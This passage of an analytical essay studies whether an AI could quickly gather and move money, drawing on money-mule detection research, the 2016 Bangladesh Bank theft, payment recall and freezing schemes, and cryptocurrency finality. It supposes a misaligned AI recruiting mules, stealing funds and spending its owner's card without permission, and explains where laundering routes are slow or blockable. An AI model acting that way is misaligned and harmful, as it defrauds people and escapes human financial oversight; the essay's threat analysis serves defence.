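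Linked accounts are harder to discover when they are at different banks. The Financial Action Task Force found in 2023 that the proceeds of online fraud often pass through several institutions and countries. If 1,000 linked accounts were spread evenly across 50 banks, each bank would see only 20 of them, and perhaps none of the payments between the other 980.

Shared databases such as Cifas's and India's partly fix this, because a bank that finds a mule can warn the rest. They also make mules harder to replace. A person reported by one bank may struggle to open an account at another, so the network would need new people as well as new accounts. Westmore and Owen want smaller payment firms and crypto companies to join such schemes too. In their data, three digital firms received 38% of the money that left by instant transfer, so better checks at a few companies could make a large difference.

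### How well detection works

Ahmad and Deodhar tested whether links between accounts help identify mules. They used five years of Indian bank records, released by the same central bank subsidiary that built India's mule-finding system. Their model treats accounts, payments, payees and addresses as points in a network, and learns from both an account's own history and the points around it. They compared it with standard models that were given the same payment histories but not the connections.

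In a test on 14,110 accounts, 373 of them belonging to confirmed mules, the network model found 337 of the mules and wrongly flagged 68 other customers. The best standard model at its chosen threshold found 222 mules and wrongly flagged 58 customers. However, the standard models were as accurate or better on the accounts they ranked as most suspicious. Of the top 100 accounts on each model's list, 99 were mules for one standard model and 92 for the network model. A bank that can review only 100 accounts might therefore do better with the simpler standard model, while the network model would find more of the less obvious mules.

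The test was easier than a bank's real task. Mules made up 2.6% of the accounts, and they are probably much rarer among a bank's customers. If only one account in 1,000 belonged to a mule and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 15% of its alerts would be correct, down from 83%. The model also had each mule's history up to the day before investigators reached their conclusion, by which time the account might have been passing on money for months. The typical mule in the data had made 1,196 transactions, and an account that lasted only five days would give the model far less history to analyze.

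Nobody knows how many mules the investigators had missed. Ahmad and Deodhar's model treats every account without a confirmed mule as innocent, so if a ring had escaped notice, the model would learn that the ring's behaviour was normal. This would matter for an AI-run network, which might not behave like the criminal networks in the data.

OCBC, a Singaporean bank, has tried a similar system on live accounts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank replaced fixed rules with a model that weighs 280 facts about each customer. A language model then writes an explanation of each alert for the bank's analysts. The analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, up from 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. The bank therefore caught roughly 270 mules a month instead of 130.

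The new system still missed about one mule in five in tests, and that figure covers only cases that somebody had reviewed. The system also relies on OCBC's own data, because banks seldom have access to the full network of payments. Staff time is a tighter limit, because the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and the analysts can investigate only about 100. The AI in the example would need 1,400 new accounts a week. If even a tenth of them were at OCBC, the analysts could not investigate them all. The bank could cover more accounts if it reviewed linked accounts as a single case. Ahmad and Deodhar suggest scoring groups of linked accounts together, but they have not yet tested this.

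### What an AI could speed up

Criminals already recruit and direct mules without meeting them. In October 2026, Latvian police detained a man who had been collecting cash from fraud victims. He said he had taken a job at a foreign company and had never met his employer, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). He received instructions by phone and messaging app. An AI could plausibly do everything his employer did, in many languages and with thousands of people at once.

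In the European operations, police found between 23 and 57 mules for every recruiter. If those ratios held in working networks, a group with 1,000 mules would have about 18 to 44 recruiters. An AI might replace the recruiters, but it would still need the 1,000 account holders. Recruiting them might also attract attention. If one person in 500 agreed to take part, recruiting 200 a day would mean contacting 100,000 people a day, some of whom would report the messages.

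Coordination could also become faster. Chainalysis found that automated crypto laundering services cleared their largest transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes at the end of 2025. Mule networks were slower and less consistent because they remained "predominantly manual", with people making each payment from their own accounts. One group advertised that same-day jobs depended on whether mules were available. If the account holders gave an AI agent their logins, it could make the payments itself without waiting for them to be available.

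An AI would still need people to pass identity checks, answer the bank's calls and carry cash. Spain in English's *12 arrested in Spain over €4.75m scheme exploiting vulnerable Ukrainian women* (2026) reports that one criminal group first opened accounts with Spanish citizens' stolen data, then switched to recruiting Ukrainian refugees to open them. Better fake identities might reduce this need, but in the Lloyds data about 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old. Even if an AI could open accounts instantly, it would have to wait a year for one to become that old, or find somebody who already had one.

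Account holders can also keep the money, change their minds or go to the police. An AI that needed 200 new account holders a day would have to recruit 73,000 people a year, any of whom might expose it. The human allies Karnofsky describes would be a more serious danger than many money mules, because a finance director at a large company, with one colleague's approval, could send more in a single payment than 1,000 of these accounts could send in a day.

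## The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank

Thieves who can send a central bank's payment orders can steal millions of dollars through only a few accounts. On February 4, 2016, hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out $951 million belonging to Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They stole $81 million through four accounts at one bank branch in Manila. American prosecutors later charged three North Korean intelligence operatives over the theft, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* (2021).

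The hackers had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers, stolen a Swift operator's login and disabled the printer that made a paper copy of each Swift message. Swift accepted the orders as genuine, so the New York Fed treated them as coming from its customer.

| Orders | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed held them and never paid |
| 1 | $20 million | The New York Fed paid it towards Sri Lanka, and the money came back |
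| 4 | $81 million | The New York Fed paid them to Manila, and thieves emptied the accounts |

### From Thursday to Tuesday

Dhaka was 11 hours ahead of New York, and Manila was 13. Most of the times below come from Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters in 2016. Several of the Manila times are allegations from Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), which held the four accounts. A New York Supreme Court judge quoted them in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023), when she allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

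| New York time | Local time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 9:55 a.m. | Dhaka, Thursday, 8:55 p.m. | The first order reaches New York, and 34 more follow |
| Later on Thursday | Dhaka, Thursday night | The New York Fed rejects all 35, the hackers resend them, and it pays five |
| Thursday, about 5 p.m. | Dhaka, Friday, about 4 a.m. | The New York Fed asks Bangladesh Bank about 12 of the orders |
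| Thursday, 11:30 p.m. | Dhaka, Friday, 10:30 a.m. | A Bangladesh Bank official finds the printer broken and leaves within an hour |
| Early on Friday | Manila, Friday afternoon | Someone withdraws $22.7 million |
| Early on Friday | Manila, Friday evening | RCBC puts a hold on the accounts, and senior managers lift it after 45 minutes |
| Friday | Dhaka, Friday night | The New York Fed begins a full review and sends two more queries |
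| Saturday, 1:30 a.m. | Dhaka, Saturday, 12:30 p.m. | Bangladesh Bank's staff print the messages and discover the theft |
| Monday, about 1 a.m. | Dhaka, Monday, about noon | Bangladesh Bank sends New York an urgent Swift message |
| By Monday evening | Colombo, by Tuesday morning | The $20 million meant for Sri Lanka has come back |
| Monday, 8:11 p.m. | Manila, Tuesday, 9:11 a.m. | RCBC's staff log back on to Swift after the holiday |
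| Monday, 10:37 p.m. | Manila, Tuesday, 11:37 a.m. | The four accounts are almost empty |
| Tuesday, 2:31 a.m. | Manila, Tuesday, 3:31 p.m. | RCBC freezes the accounts |

Only $68,305 was left to freeze, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*.

The hackers sent their orders just before the weekend in Bangladesh, which falls on Friday and Saturday. The American and Philippine weekend began a day later, and Monday was a Philippine holiday for Chinese New Year.

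| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | Closed | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| New York | Open | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Manila | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

After Thursday, the three cities had no working day in common until Tuesday. The money had left the four accounts by the time business opened in New York that morning.

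Bangladesh Bank's staff discovered the theft while about $58 million was still at RCBC, and the money stayed there for almost three more days. Their Swift connection was down, so they searched the New York Fed's website for other contact details. They found an email address that employees checked only on weekdays, and wrote to it three times on Saturday, asking the New York Fed to stop all payments. They also phoned and sent a fax, but nobody answered.

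The New York Fed had another chance to act on Monday, when employees arrived at 7:30 a.m. and the urgent message was in the system, about 15 hours before the accounts were almost empty. But it didn't tell Bangladesh Bank until that evening that it had alerted the correspondent banks. An earlier alert might not have helped, because 7:30 a.m. in New York was 8:30 p.m. on a public holiday in Manila. RCBC was logged off Swift, so somebody would probably have had to phone an RCBC manager at home.

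RCBC and Bangladesh Bank disagree about how RCBC handled the stop requests on Tuesday morning. RCBC told a Philippine Senate committee that the requests were badly formatted and not marked urgent, so they sat among other unread messages until the evening. Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC's head office forwarded them to the branch that morning, and that the branch finished emptying the accounts less than an hour later.

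### Why thirty orders failed

All 35 orders failed at first because they lacked the names of correspondent banks. The hackers fixed this and sent the orders again the same day (Bentley, 2016, *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*). The formatting fault delayed them, but it can't explain why the New York Fed then paid five orders and held the other 30.

A spelling mistake saved $20 million, about 2% of what the hackers had asked for, though early reports such as Reuters' *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) gave it much of the credit for stopping the theft. The hackers had written "fundation" for "foundation" in the order for Sri Lanka. The New York Fed had already paid that order by the time anyone questioned the word. Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and a Sri Lankan bank both contacted Bangladesh Bank, and this led to the money's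 return.

The New York Fed says it held the 30 orders for a sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. Das and Spicer traced its concern to the word "Jupiter". RCBC's branch was on Jupiter Street, and an oil tanker and a shipping company of the same name were under American sanctions against Iran. Neither had anything to do with the theft, but the false alarm made the Fed's reviewers look closely at the fraudulent payments, which one person familiar with the case called a "total fluke". At most banks, false alarms like this waste reviewers' time.

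The sanctions match has the best support of the four explanations, but it does not by itself explain why the four orders to Manila were paid, since they also contained the word "Jupiter". Those four had gone through automatically, and the New York Fed typically looked for unusual payments a day after customers requested them. Its employees may also have had other reasons for suspicion. Their first query, on Thursday evening, mentioned that the orders would pay individuals, while Das and Spicer's sources say the alarm over "Jupiter" came on Friday. In July, Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, was still asking why the New York Fed had treated the five orders differently.

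The New York Fed was already reviewing the 30 orders when Bangladesh Bank sent its first stop request on Saturday, so the requests did not cause the hold. Fed employees probably saw none of the requests before Monday. At most, the requests kept anyone from releasing the orders later.

The orders were unusual in several ways that a real-time fraud check could have detected. Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed only 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and a source close to the bank said none had paid an individual. On February 4, it appeared to send 35 in about four hours, most of them to individuals. A limit of ten payments a day would have stopped most of the orders but could still have let five through. Holding any payment to an individual until somebody at Bangladesh Bank confirmed it would have stopped all four payments to Manila.

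The $951 million total stood out less at the New York Fed than at Bangladesh Bank, because the New York Fed handled about $800 billion in payments a day and the total was roughly 0.1% of that. About ten employees processed orders from foreign central banks, and they could find 100 waiting in the morning.

### Casinos, courts and recovered money

The four accounts at RCBC were under false names. Bangladesh Bank alleges that a branch employee overrode the limit on cash withdrawals and handed over a cardboard box full of money. Over the next few days, most of the $81 million went into Philippine casinos, which were then exempt from the country's anti-money-laundering law. Philippine law also prevented the authorities from freezing stolen money, even in a bank, until somebody had filed a criminal case. The Philippines extended its anti-money-laundering law to casinos in 2017.

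The Philippine government recovered $15 million from a casino owner and returned it to Bangladesh, according to bdnews24 (2026), which puts the amount still missing at $66.4 million. Bangladesh Bank got back everything that went towards Sri Lanka but less than a fifth of what reached Manila, largely because banks questioned the Sri Lankan payment before anyone could withdraw it.

The Philippine central bank fined RCBC a record 1 billion pesos (about $21 million) in 2016. A Philippine court convicted the branch manager, Maia Deguito, of money laundering in 2019. She was the only person the Philippines had indicted, according to the Inquirer's *US Court warns PH defendants in Bangladesh heist to answer raps*. She said she had followed senior officials' instructions and was a scapegoat.

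Bangladesh Bank's main lawsuit against RCBC is in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. An appeal court dismissed three of the claims in 2024 but let the rest proceed (The Daily Star, *NY court allows BB’s lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*). The case was still undecided in April 2026, when the judge agreed to keep some of RCBC's documents secret (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026).

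In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). The order does not seem to have produced any money yet. The criminal investigation in Bangladesh is also unfinished. The police missed the November 25, 2026 deadline for their report, and the court postponed it for the 100th time, to December 30.

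### Changes at the New York Fed and Swift

The New York Fed tightened security on Bangladesh Bank's transfers immediately after the theft, according to American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. The New York Fed also set up a 24-hour emergency hotline for about 250 account holders, mostly foreign central banks. Bangladesh Bank could have used a hotline like this to reach someone in New York on Saturday instead of waiting until Monday. But the New York Fed would still have needed to find someone in Manila who could freeze the accounts before the branch reopened.

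Swift denied responsibility for weaknesses in how Bangladesh Bank had set up its system, but it started a Customer Security Programme, which sets minimum security standards for the banks on its network and requires them to report each year on whether they comply. It also began offering banks a daily summary of their payment messages through a separate channel, so that they could spot false orders even if hackers had tampered with the banks' own records. A summary like this could have exposed the theft on Friday morning, when the official in Dhaka thought the only problem was the printer.

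### What faster thinking would have changed

An AI might well have avoided the hackers' careless mistakes. With correct formatting, they would not have had to send a second round of orders, and correct spelling might have let the $20 million through, although an official at the Sri Lankan bank also thought the payment was suspiciously large for the country. The match with "Jupiter" was bad luck that faster thinking would not necessarily have prevented.

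Sending the orders faster would have gained the thieves very little. The New York Fed received the first one when it was almost 11 p.m. in Manila, so nobody could have withdrawn money from the branch until the next day. The slow response also helped the thieves, because they still had $58 million to collect after a long weekend.

Most of the operation took place before the hackers sent any orders. Somebody had opened the Manila accounts in May 2015, about 270 days before the thieves emptied them. The judge in New York wrote that the theft began with the opening of these accounts, before the hack. Sending and correcting the orders took less than a day, so doing it instantly would have shortened the whole operation by less than 0.4%. The accounts sat unused for almost nine months, so the thieves may not have needed all that time. An AI that broke into the bank sooner could have used the accounts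 sooner, but it would still have needed them open before it sent the money.

An AI would also have needed people to withdraw the money, carry cash and deal with the casinos. If the New York Fed had paid all 35 orders, these people would have had hundreds of millions of dollars more to move. One branch had to override its cash limit to pay out part of the $81 million, and it might have struggled to pay out the extra money.

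Faster thinking could have helped the banks more than the thieves. An AI that read the New York Fed's email on Saturday could have raised the alarm while 72% of the money sent to Manila was still at RCBC. But if Bangladesh Bank's account is correct, RCBC had already put a hold on the accounts on Friday evening, and its own managers lifted the hold.

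## Getting money back after it has moved

Bangladesh Bank lost most of the money that reached Manila because the accounts there were almost empty by the time RCBC froze them. But with some kinds of payment, the payer's bank can take the money back without first tracing where it went.

### Payments that banks can undo

Cards give payers the strongest rights. A cardholder who did not authorise a purchase, or never received the goods, can ask for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller's bank. That bank then collects it from the seller, and usually bears the loss if the seller has disappeared. ACH debits work similarly.

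If the payer sent the money, the payer's bank usually has to ask the receiving bank to return it. This request is called a recall, and the receiving bank can refuse it. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises fraud victims to ask their bank for both a recall and a letter of indemnity, which promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall turns out to be wrong.

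| Payment | Who can act | Usual time allowed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | The cardholder, through the card issuer | About 120 days | The seller can contest the claim |
| ACH debit from a consumer | The payer's bank | About 60 days | The consumer says the debit was unauthorised |
| ACH debit from a business | The payer's bank | Two banking days | The business notices in time |
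| ACH credit sent in error | The sender or its bank | Five banking days | The money is still in the account |
| Wire, FedNow or RTP payment | The sender's bank, by asking for a recall | Hours matter more than any formal limit | The receiving bank agrees, often with the recipient's consent |
| Pix payment obtained by fraud | The victim's bank | 80 days | The receiving bank accepts that it was fraud and finds money to return |

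### Refunds that leave the thief with the money

A victim can get a refund even if nobody recovers the stolen money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 per claim but cut it to £85,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

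UK victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud received £249.6 million in the year to March 2026, and 89% of the money they claimed in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The 89% covers only eligible claims that banks had closed, for payments over the UK's Faster Payments system. The Independent reported that customers made about 109,000 claims in the first six months of the reimbursement scheme, but only 77,000 were eligible. In the first nine months, banks resolved 84% of claims within five business days (Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*).

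These figures do not measure how much the banks took back from fraudsters. If a victim loses £10,000 and the receiving bank freezes £1,000 of it, the victim may still get a full refund, but the thief has £9,000 to spend. An AI that had obtained money by deception could likewise spend whatever the bank had not frozen.

Reimbursement may still make fraud harder, because receiving banks now have a financial reason to look for mule accounts. An independent evaluation found that Britain's policies on these scams reduced losses and brought net benefits in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, replied that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud". It added that figures based on payment dates are incomplete, because victims of investment and romance scams may not realise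 they have been defrauded until long afterwards. This second point is a fair criticism of first-year results, though it comes from the industry that pays the refunds.

### The race to freeze the money

To recover money from a thief, a bank has to freeze it before the thief sends it on. In the Lloyds data on mule accounts, more than half the money had left the accounts within an hour.

Since 2018, an FBI team has asked banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it took up 3,900 cases in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States and works out to about 52% for transfers abroad.

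These cases are a small and unusual selection. The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime that year, with losses of $20.9 billion. The team acted on about 0.4% of those complaints, and banks froze money equal to about 3% of the losses. The team contacts the recipient's bank only if a case meets its criteria, and the average case involved almost $300,000. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency. The 58% also includes all the money that banks froze, whether or not the victim has received it.

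Some thieves leave stolen money in the receiving account for days. In July 2024, a Singapore company sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier's account in Timor-Leste and discovered the fraud four days later, after a weekend. Singapore's police asked for help through I-GRIP, INTERPOL's system for stopping payments across borders. Within another day or two, the authorities had secured $39 million (92%), according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024). An instant freeze would have saved at most two days, because the first four passed before anybody knew about the fraud.

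I-GRIP also helped Singapore and Oman block a $6.6 million transfer in 2026 (INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*, 2026) and South Korea recover $3.91 million in full from Dubai (INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*). But police forces made more than 1,000 I-GRIP requests a year in 2024 and 2025, according to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), and the cases in press releases are probably among the most successful. According to Finextra's *Sibos*, an INTERPOL officer told a banking conference that he could not yet release statistics on the system's use.

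Thieves who spread the money out are harder to catch. The FBI says someone who takes over a victim's account may send 50 or more ACH payments at once to different accounts at several banks. Its team now also asks for freezes on the "second hop", meaning the accounts that received money from the first set of accounts.

### Brazil's return mechanism

Brazil has gone further by building this kind of tracing into Pix. Its return mechanism, MED, requires the recipient's bank to block money when the victim's bank reports a fraud. On average, victims recovered only 9.3% of the value they contested in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The central bank blamed the low rate on a rule that let banks freeze only the first account to receive the money, which fraudsters quickly emptied.

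In October 2025, banks had to add a button to their apps for disputing a payment. A new version of MED became compulsory on February 2, 2026, but tracing beyond the first account did not begin until May 11, according to the timetable in Banco Central do Brasil's *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026). The new process works as follows:

1. The victim's bank reports the fraud to a central directory.
2. The directory traces later payments, and an algorithm picks out the ones most likely to have carried the stolen money.
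3. The banks that received those payments block whatever they can find, then take up to seven days to decide whether each payment was part of the fraud.
4. The victim's bank has 72 hours to start the return, and the directory sends requests to one account after another until the victim has the full amount or no money is left.

In the central bank's example, a victim loses $1,000. The first account to receive it is empty, but banks find $200, $50 and $750 in later ones, so the victim gets everything back. Under the old rules, the victim would have got nothing back. Blocking the money before reviewing the case also keeps a slow review from giving the thief more time to move it.

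It is too early to say how much this has raised the recovery rate. The central bank was still drawing up measures of the system's effectiveness in March 2026. The percentages available for Brazil, the United States and the UK also measure different things.

| Scheme | Result | How it is calculated | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI team, 2025 | 58% | Money frozen, divided by attempted thefts in the team's cases | Over 99% of complaints, and whether victims got the frozen money |
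| Pix, 2025 | 9.3% | Money recovered, divided by money that customers contested | Frauds that nobody contested |
| UK refunds, early 2026 | 89% | Refunds, divided by losses in eligible closed claims | Ineligible and open claims, and money taken back from fraudsters |

The FBI's recovery rate is six times Brazil's, but the rates aren't a direct comparison of the two countries' banks. The FBI's team works on a few thousand mostly large transfers, while Brazil's figure covers contested payments of any size.

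Making payments easier to reverse also creates a new kind of fraud, in which someone makes a legitimate payment and then falsely claims to be a victim. A shop that has already handed over the goods can then lose the money too. In September 2026, Brazil gave recipients 80 days instead of 30 to challenge refunds based on fraud claims, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026).

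### Citibank's mistaken payment

Even if the sender finds the money, the recipient may have a legal right to keep it. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead, it wired them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay a loan that wasn't due until 2023. The three people who approved the payment had misunderstood the software's settings.

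Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but ten investment managers kept about $500 million. They relied on a New York rule called "discharge for value", which can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a real debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake.

In February 2021, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders because they had reasonably believed Citibank was repaying the loan on purpose. He found that a mistake of that size by such a large bank would have been almost unheard of. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. It held that the rule didn't apply because the loan was not yet due, and because the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked Citibank about the payment.

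Citibank spotted its mistake within a day, but the appeal ruling came almost 25 months after the mistake. Citibank had unusually good prospects of recovery because it knew who had the money and a court had ordered the lenders not to spend it in the meantime. If the recipient had been an unknown company that spent everything in the first week, Citibank might have recovered very little even after winning the appeal.

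### Recovering money from an AI

An AI agent could send stolen money on within seconds, so the first account would probably be empty even if it was frozen after only 15 minutes. Brazil's tracing could follow the money to the next account, but only within Pix and only while some of it remained in an account.

Banks can't return money that someone has withdrawn as cash. Cryptocurrency in a private wallet is also difficult to recover, although some stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens.

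A chargeback may recover money that an AI has spent on a service, but it can't undo the AI's use of that service. Suppose an AI uses its owner's card without permission to rent $3,000 of computing for a weekend, and the owner notices two weeks later. A chargeback could return the $3,000, but the cloud company would bear the loss and the AI would already have used the computers. If the AI had instead ordered hardware with a three-week delivery time, the seller could still cancel the order. The risk of chargebacks gives sellers a reason to check new customers or limit how much they can buy, which might slow the AI before it got anything.

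Honest sellers can often keep the money even if the buyer stole it. Pix's tracing takes money back from users only if banks have confirmed that those users were involved in the fraud, and a diagram in Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026) shows the tracing stopping at sellers who acted in good faith. If an AI paid an honest supplier with stolen money, this system might therefore be unable to recover it.

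Most of these remedies also require someone to complain. If an AI spent its own lawful earnings, there would be no victim to do so. An owner who had given an agent a password might not qualify for a refund. American rules generally don't treat an electronic transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the other party access to the account, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that party's transfers.

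Pix has one measure that doesn't depend on a complaint. A receiving bank that suspects fraud can block an incoming payment for up to 72 hours while it investigates, and since September 2025 this has covered business accounts as well as personal ones. The block could stop even a very fast payer, but only if the bank became suspicious before the money left the receiving account.

### The case for keeping some payments slow

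If victims usually notice too late, one solution is to delay payments. A payment that takes a day to become final gives the payer a day to cancel it, and if they do, the bank doesn't have to trace the money through other accounts.

However, delaying every payment would seriously burden ordinary users. Suppose that 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent and a fifth of victims notice within a day. A one-day delay would stop 200 frauds but hold up a million payments, or 5,000 for each fraud stopped. Workers would wait longer for their wages, and a family with an urgent bill might have to borrow to cover it.

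If banks delayed only large payments to new recipients, they might hold up just 20,000 of the million payments, including 800 of the frauds. If a fifth of those victims noticed in time, the delay would stop 160 frauds, or one for every 125 payments delayed. Most everyday payments would be unaffected, since 71% of Pix payments are for R$100 (a little under $20) or less. Some people would still suffer, such as a home buyer whose purchase fell through because the deposit arrived a day late.

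I would therefore keep small payments instant and delay unusually large ones to new recipients, with a quick way for a person to approve urgent cases. The delay would give a company's staff a chance to catch an AI agent sending $5 million to an unfamiliar supplier. It would do little about an agent that spent modest sums with existing suppliers, and it would not help if the same agent also checked the company's payments.

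## Cryptocurrency as a faster channel

Banks can delay large payments because every bank transfer passes through them, but a cryptocurrency payment can move from one address to another without going through a bank. An AI agent could send $5 million to an unfamiliar supplier at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without any bank employee seeing the payment first. The time saved depends on how soon the supplier can trust the payment and whether the money has to start or finish in a bank account.

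### When a blockchain payment becomes final

Bitcoin records payments in batches called blocks. Computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the first to solve it adds the next block, about once every ten minutes. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old payment requires redoing that block and every later one. The network treats the longest chain of blocks as the true record.

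A dishonest buyer with a lot of computing power could exploit this by paying a seller, then secretly building a rival chain in which the same coins go back to the buyer. If the rival chain overtakes the public one after the seller has handed over the goods, the payment disappears. Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, calculated in *Bitcoin* how long a seller should wait to be reasonably safe.

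Suppose the attacker has a share q of the network's computing power, and honest users have the rest, p = 1 − q. If q is smaller than p, an attacker who is z blocks behind has a (q/p)ᶻ chance of ever catching up. With 10% of the power, that is one in nine from one block behind and about one in 531,000 from six blocks behind. The true risk is higher, because the attacker has been building the rival chain while the seller waited. Nakamoto assumed that the number of blocks the attacker finds in that time, k, follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ = zq/p. The chance that the attack succeeds is then

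P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), adding up the terms from k = 0 to k = z

By Nakamoto's formula, an attacker with 10% of the network's computing power has a 0.024% chance, or about one in 4,100, of reversing a payment after the seller has waited for six blocks. Six blocks take an hour on average, but their timing is random, and about 12% of the time they take more than 90 minutes. Allowing for this variation, which the formula ignores, raises the risk to 0.059%, or one in 1,700.

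The wait grows quickly against a stronger attacker. These are the waits that Nakamoto found would keep the risk below 0.1%:

| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks to wait for | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | About 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | About 57 hours |

Newer blockchains are faster. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and people who have deposited money as a guarantee of good behaviour vote on it. A block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes, and attackers who reversed it after that would stand to lose at least a third of all the deposits. Solana has typically taken about 13 seconds to finalise a block, and in 2025 its operators approved a redesign meant to cut this to a fraction of a second. Sellers often accept small payments before they are final.

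Technical rules determine when a cryptocurrency payment is final, while the law defines that moment for a bank payment system. The people who run a blockchain can sometimes override this technical finality. In 2022, a hacker created about $570 million of tokens on a blockchain linked to the crypto exchange Binance. The blockchain's operators halted it, and the hacker got away with only about $115 million, according to Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*.

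### From a bank account to a wallet and back

Converting dollars to cryptocurrency requires an on-ramp, usually an exchange, and converting back requires an off-ramp. The table follows $100,000 from a bank account to an exchange, a private wallet, a second exchange and back to a bank. Between the first exchange and the second, the money moves as stablecoins on Ethereum. The times are illustrative but reflect common practice.

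| Step | Established business using wires | New customer using ACH |
|---|---|---|
| The exchanges check the customer's identity | Already done | 1 day |
| The customer can withdraw stablecoins bought with the deposit | 1 hour | 7 days |
| The stablecoins reach the private wallet | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The stablecoins reach the second exchange | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The dollars reach the bank | 1 hour | 1 day |
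| Total | 2.5 hours | About 9 days |

The blockchain transfer takes half an hour in both cases, which is a fifth of the business's total but about 0.2% of the new customer's. Most of the new customer's wait comes from a hold on withdrawals. Like brokers, exchanges often let new customers buy immediately but not withdraw, because if an ACH deposit bounces, they can't recover the crypto once it has been withdrawn. They may also impose a hold after a customer changes a password or adds a new withdrawal address.

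On a weekday, the business could have wired the money directly between the banks in about an hour, so using crypto made the payment slower. Crypto saves more time at weekends and across borders. The hypothetical payment to Asia that took 79 hours could have been final in about 15 minutes if the buyer had already held stablecoins and the supplier had been willing to keep them. If the supplier wanted local currency, its exchange or bank might still have asked for an invoice.

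Limits on payments can matter more than their speed. In 2023, the British bank NatWest capped customers' payments to crypto exchanges at £1,000 a day and £5,000 in any 30 days. At that rate, one customer would need more than 16 years to move £1 million. In the EU, an exchange sending more than €1,000 to a customer's private wallet must check that the customer controls it.

An AI that earned cryptocurrency and spent it directly would avoid both the on-ramp and the off-ramp. A thief who steals cryptocurrency also skips the on-ramp, so large thefts give a good idea of how fast cryptocurrency can move and who can stop it.

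### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, one of the largest crypto exchanges, according to *The Bybit Hack* by the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. Almost all of it was ether, Ethereum's own currency, or tokens tied to it. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. The amount was nearly twice what TRM believes North Korea stole in all of 2024.

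The money stolen from Bybit was in a cold wallet, which keeps its secret keys offline so that nobody can spend from it without human approval. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* traces the theft to a compromise of the software Bybit used to sign transfers. Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. Marino and Juels recommend human signatures as one safeguard for AI agents' wallets, but a signature gives little protection if the signers can't trust what is on their screens.

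The thieves converted the ether more slowly than they had stolen it. Within 11 days of the theft, by March 4, they had turned 83% of it, worth about $1 billion, into bitcoin held in 6,954 wallets, according to figures ForkLog reported from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. That was roughly $90 million a day, about twice what Chainalysis estimated for all the Chinese-language laundering networks combined. But many of those networks turn cryptocurrency into bank deposits, which is harder than exchanging one cryptocurrency for another.

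Zhou published two estimates of where the money was, the second of them in April (also reported by ForkLog):

| Date | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4, 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| April 21, 2025 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

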